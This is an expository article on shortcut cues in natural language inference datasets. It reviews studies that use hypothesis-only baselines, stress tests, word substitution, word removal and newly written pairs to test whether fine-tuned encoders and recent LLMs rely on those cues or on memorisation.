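A classifier that sees only one sentence cannot detect other cues. Feng and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label. Neither word is informative alone, so a classifier with one sentence can only guess, while a model with both can score 100% without understanding anything. To look for a natural equivalent in SNLI, they gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain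 equal to 15% of the pairs BERT had missed. In one pair, adding "camera" changed the answer for "The young boy is crying" from entailment to the correct label, contradiction. The most similar training pairs had children smiling at cameras.

Deleting the easy pairs from the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in entailments and neutral pairs and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels.

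### Does the full model use the cue?

A cue in the data may allow a model to ignore the premise, but it doesn't prove that the model does so. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly and edited each premise so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally came with a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

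A RoBERTa model given both sentences labeled about 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly. There were 50 pairs for each change of label, and accuracy ranged from 42% on neutral pairs edited into entailments to 90% on contradictions edited into entailments. The model clearly uses the premise, but it scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set, so the hypothesis cues may still have caused some of its errors on the edited pairs. The edits could also have made the inferences harder.

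Elazar and colleagues replaced each premise with a random one, which requires no new writing and should make the label neutral. They then counted how often a model's original answer of "entailment" or "contradiction" changed. Across twelve fine-tuned models, only 47–82% of these answers changed on MultiNLI. On RTE, an older dataset whose two labels are entailment and non-entailment, 97–100% changed.

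Part of that difference may come from the labels. On RTE the test covers only answers of "entailment", while on MultiNLI it also covers contradictions. A model that labels two unrelated sentences a contradiction may be misjudging whether they describe the same event, rather than ignoring the premise. The test also fails to detect the overlap shortcut, because random pairs share few words and a model that relied entirely on shared words would pass.

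The problem was easy to fix, whatever its cause. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises and the label neutral to the training data, T5-large's figure rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. Adding solved examples to a prompt can have the opposite effect. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its answers with no examples but only 62.0% with three examples of each label, even though its accuracy improved.

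### Adding words that leave the label unchanged

To test a suspected cause such as overlap or length, an analyst can change that property and keep the rest of the pair the same. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* does this by adding statements that are always true. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails the hypothesis plus "and true is true", and the same reasoning holds for contradictions and neutral pairs. The researchers altered every pair in the development sets in three ways:

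- For the word overlap test, they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- For the negation test, they added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- For the length mismatch test, they added "and true is true" five times to the premise.

People could still do the task. Their labels matched the gold label on 91% of the overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs that the researchers checked, close to the 88.7% for individual annotators on ordinary MultiNLI. The models, all sentence encoders, did much worse on the altered pairs. These are the matched results:

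| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| DGA | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% |
| Rivercorners | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| CBOW | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

The name of the overlap test is misleading, because the added words lower overlap. In the paper's example, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent." Containment is 3/6, or 50%. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis adds three distinct new words, reducing containment to 3/9, or 33%. The test therefore measures whether a model wrongly rejects an entailment when the sentences share fewer words. It can't show whether high overlap leads to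 false entailments. As expected, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 35% to 86% of InferSent's errors.

After reading through the model's errors, the researchers had concluded that words such as "not" push it towards answering "contradiction". The negation test contradicted this explanation. Adding "and false is not true" did not produce more false answers of "contradiction". It produced more false answers of "neutral", probably because the phrase adds five new words.

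Comparing the negation test with the overlap test gives a better estimate of the effect of negation than comparing it with the original pairs, because both tests add a similar phrase. Accuracy on the negation test is 19 to 35 points lower than on the original pairs, but only 3 to 10 points lower than on the overlap test. The smaller difference still includes the effect of two extra words, so a proper control would be an equally long statement without a negation.

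The researchers also retrained the BiLSTM on copies of the training pairs that contained "and false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, but 49.0% when they used "green is not red" in the test instead, so it had learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant statements in general.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models trained on MultiNLI and trained them a little further on examples from each stress test. If a few examples close the gap between accuracy on the stress test and on the original test set, they attribute the weakness to the original training data. If accuracy doesn't improve, they attribute it to the model. With 100 examples, ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy on the overlap and negation tests. But those examples all contained the same added phrase as the test, so ESIM may have learned only to ignore that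 phrase. Using different wording for training and testing would make the experiment more convincing.

Neither ESIM nor Decomposable Attention improved much on the length test, though ESIM had lost only 2.5 points there. On the numerical stress test, 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap but substantially lowered its MultiNLI accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that the numerical test had its own shortcut. About 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral. Three simple rules score above 80% on the test. A challenge set therefore needs the same checks for cues as the benchmark it is meant to improve on.

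### Replacing a word in both sentences

Added phrases sound odd and change both overlap and length. The MERGE test of Zgreabăn and colleagues avoids these problems by replacing words instead. If "girl" becomes "woman" in both sentences, the pair usually keeps its label, and its overlap, length and grammar stay the same.

The replacement words come from models trained to fill in masked words. A replacement must be at least as probable in its context as the original word, belong to the same word class and be absent from the original sentences. It must also fit both the premise and the hypothesis. Zgreabăn and colleagues took up to 20 variants per word class for each original pair. They had 3,663 usable original pairs from the matched development set. In a final check of 100 variants per dataset, they accepted all 100 from the matched set, 98 from the mismatched set and 91 from SNLI.

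An original pair counts as correct only if the model labels at least a given share of its variants correctly. When the required share was about 50%, most models matched their accuracy on the original pairs, and when it was higher, they scored lower. The fine-tuned models included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The two LLMs were Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't cover the strongest current systems.

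The 50% figure is hard to interpret on its own. Averaged over all possible thresholds, this score equals ordinary accuracy on the variants. A model that is equally accurate on variants and originals must therefore score below its original accuracy at some threshold, unless it gets either all or none of each pair's variants right. The size of the drop matters more than whether there is one. If a model got 90% of variants right and its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 20 variants right for only 12% of pairs.

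Replacing verbs generally caused more trouble than replacing nouns or adjectives. Word replacement could also test explanations for a weak slice. For example, travel pairs containing "island" were difficult for a DistilBERT model trained on government text. If the word itself was the problem, replacing "island" with "town" in both sentences should raise accuracy. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would more likely be something else in those pairs.

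MERGE leaves shortcuts in place by design. A hypothesis-only classifier still scores 51% on the MultiNLI variants, so a model can pass by relying on these shortcuts.

### Removing and shuffling words

Removing information that a person would need tests cues more directly. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences in up to 100 ways per pair. RoBERTa-large gave the gold label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of matched MultiNLI pairs, but with 100 attempts even random guessing would almost always succeed once. A more useful result is that, when RoBERTa got the original pair right, it also gave the gold label to 71% of the shuffled versions on average.

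Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied this approach to eight LLMs in November 2026. They changed the test data in ways that included removing all nouns, removing all verbs, shuffling the words and deleting the premise. They used 19 kinds of change on the open models and about half as many on most of the commercially hosted ones. For comparison, they also tested fine-tuned encoders and the ANLI dataset, which is harder and has fewer easy cues because its writers tried to fool a model.

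The models differ in accuracy on intact pairs, so the study measures how much of the score above chance survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy on changed pairs − c) / (accuracy on intact pairs − c)

Here c is chance accuracy, which is 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa-base scores 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% with the nouns removed, so R is (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

| System | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
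|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | 81% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 79% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 71% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 64% | 58% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 66% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons first | 43% | 38% | 60% | 68% |

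When nouns are removed, every system that answers directly keeps 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size makes little difference, since the two OLMo models are almost equal on MultiNLI. The difference between the datasets is much smaller when verbs are removed. Cues may therefore not fully explain it, and ANLI's passages, many of them from Wikipedia, may depend more on nouns.

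Grok 4.7 is the exception, with similar figures for MultiNLI and ANLI. It was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it labelled only 400 pairs per task. Its MultiNLI figure has a margin of roughly ±13 points, so we can't yet tell whether reasoning models in general behave differently.

Removing words also biased some models towards one label. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs, and Muse Glimmer to 96%. Where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could see a model's score for each label, they corrected for this by subtracting that label's average score over all pairs, then choosing the label with the highest result. Using this "centred" accuracy raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%. They couldn't correct the results for Mistral Large 3 or Grok, so Mistral's 36%, the bottom of the MultiNLI range, may be too low.

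### Memorisation or shortcuts

LLMs might do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because they saw the originals in training. If so, their performance should drop least on the texts they are most likely to have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

They asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a hidden word from each pair. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the pair, the model recovered it in 29% of MultiNLI pairs and 27–34% of ANLI pairs, depending on the round. They also measured the probability that each model assigned to the least likely words in each pair. OLMo 3 32B assigned these words the highest probabilities in the first two ANLI rounds, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

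The most direct check was a search of the public pre-training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-token sequences. It found 21% of MultiNLI premises and over 70% of the premises in the first two ANLI rounds. The models had probably seen more of ANLI's source text, yet they handled damaged ANLI pairs worse. Premises found in the data had no consistent advantage over the others. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

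The search would miss paraphrased copies, and no one outside the companies can run it for the hosted models. But RoBERTa has the same pattern as the LLMs, and its robustness comes from training on MultiNLI's separate training pairs.

If shortcuts explain a weak slice, removing part of the input should lower accuracy less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, as long as the words that carry the cues remain. For OLMo 3 32B, removing nouns lowered accuracy on these easy pairs by 7.5 points less than on hard pairs, and removing the premise lowered it by 18.1 points less. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", lowered accuracy more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same reversal. The other five models did not show the pattern consistently on MultiNLI, and for GPT-4o, removing nouns lowered accuracy by 9.2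 points more on the easy pairs.

Robustness can also come from what a model already knows. In BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, models could often answer yes-or-no questions correctly without the evidence passage, although a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always choosing the most common answer. High retention on a slice is therefore a reason to look for cues, but it doesn't prove that the slice contains them.

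### Writing fresh pairs

New pairs can separate memorisation from shortcuts because no model has seen them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding MultiNLI's best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels. The final set of 368 contains 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, 148 without its cues and 52 made from successive versions of Wikipedia sentences.

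The table compares the first two groups. The last four columns show R, the share of above-chance performance that remains.

| Model | Intact, MultiNLI style | Intact, cue-free | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
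| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | – | – |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs remain, the reverse is true for all seven models tested. Memorisation can't explain either result.

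With so few pairs, each model's difference has a margin of roughly ±15 points, so a gap like DeepSeek's four points is too small to be evidence on its own. All eight models also answered the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate experiments would be. The reversal when only nouns and verbs were left fits the loss of cue words much better than it fits the cue-free hypotheses simply being harder. Those hypotheses were also longer, but if they were simply harder, they should have stayed harder in that test.

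Every model got 93–98% of the intact cue-free pairs right, only one to five points below its score on the MultiNLI-style pairs. The models use cues when they are available, but they can usually make the inference without them. A shortcut in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability the shortcut replaces. These were clear cases, since the researchers kept only pairs on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label and nobody reported a problem. The models might do worse on cue-free pairs that are ambiguous or need longer reasoning.

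Test pairs written by an LLM can contain new cues, so they are worth checking. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three LLMs write SNLI-style hypotheses using the original workers' instructions. A BERT model given only the hypotheses scored 86–96% on the LLM-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs, usually to contradict what the people in the premise were doing.

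Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for cues with a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 41.9% on the cue-free pairs, 65.5% on the new MultiNLI-style pairs and 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. The new MultiNLI-style pairs therefore seem to have stronger cues than MultiNLI. However, the classifier was trained on MultiNLI, so it could not detect habits peculiar to the two LLMs that wrote the new hypotheses. Detecting those would require a classifier trained on other hypotheses by the same LLMs.

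To test a weak slice this way, an analyst would write pairs that differ mainly in the suspected cause. For high overlap, the analyst could write 100 entailments and 100 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, then 100 of each with low overlap and similar sentence lengths. At least two people should label each pair. Most of the 368 pairs had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.
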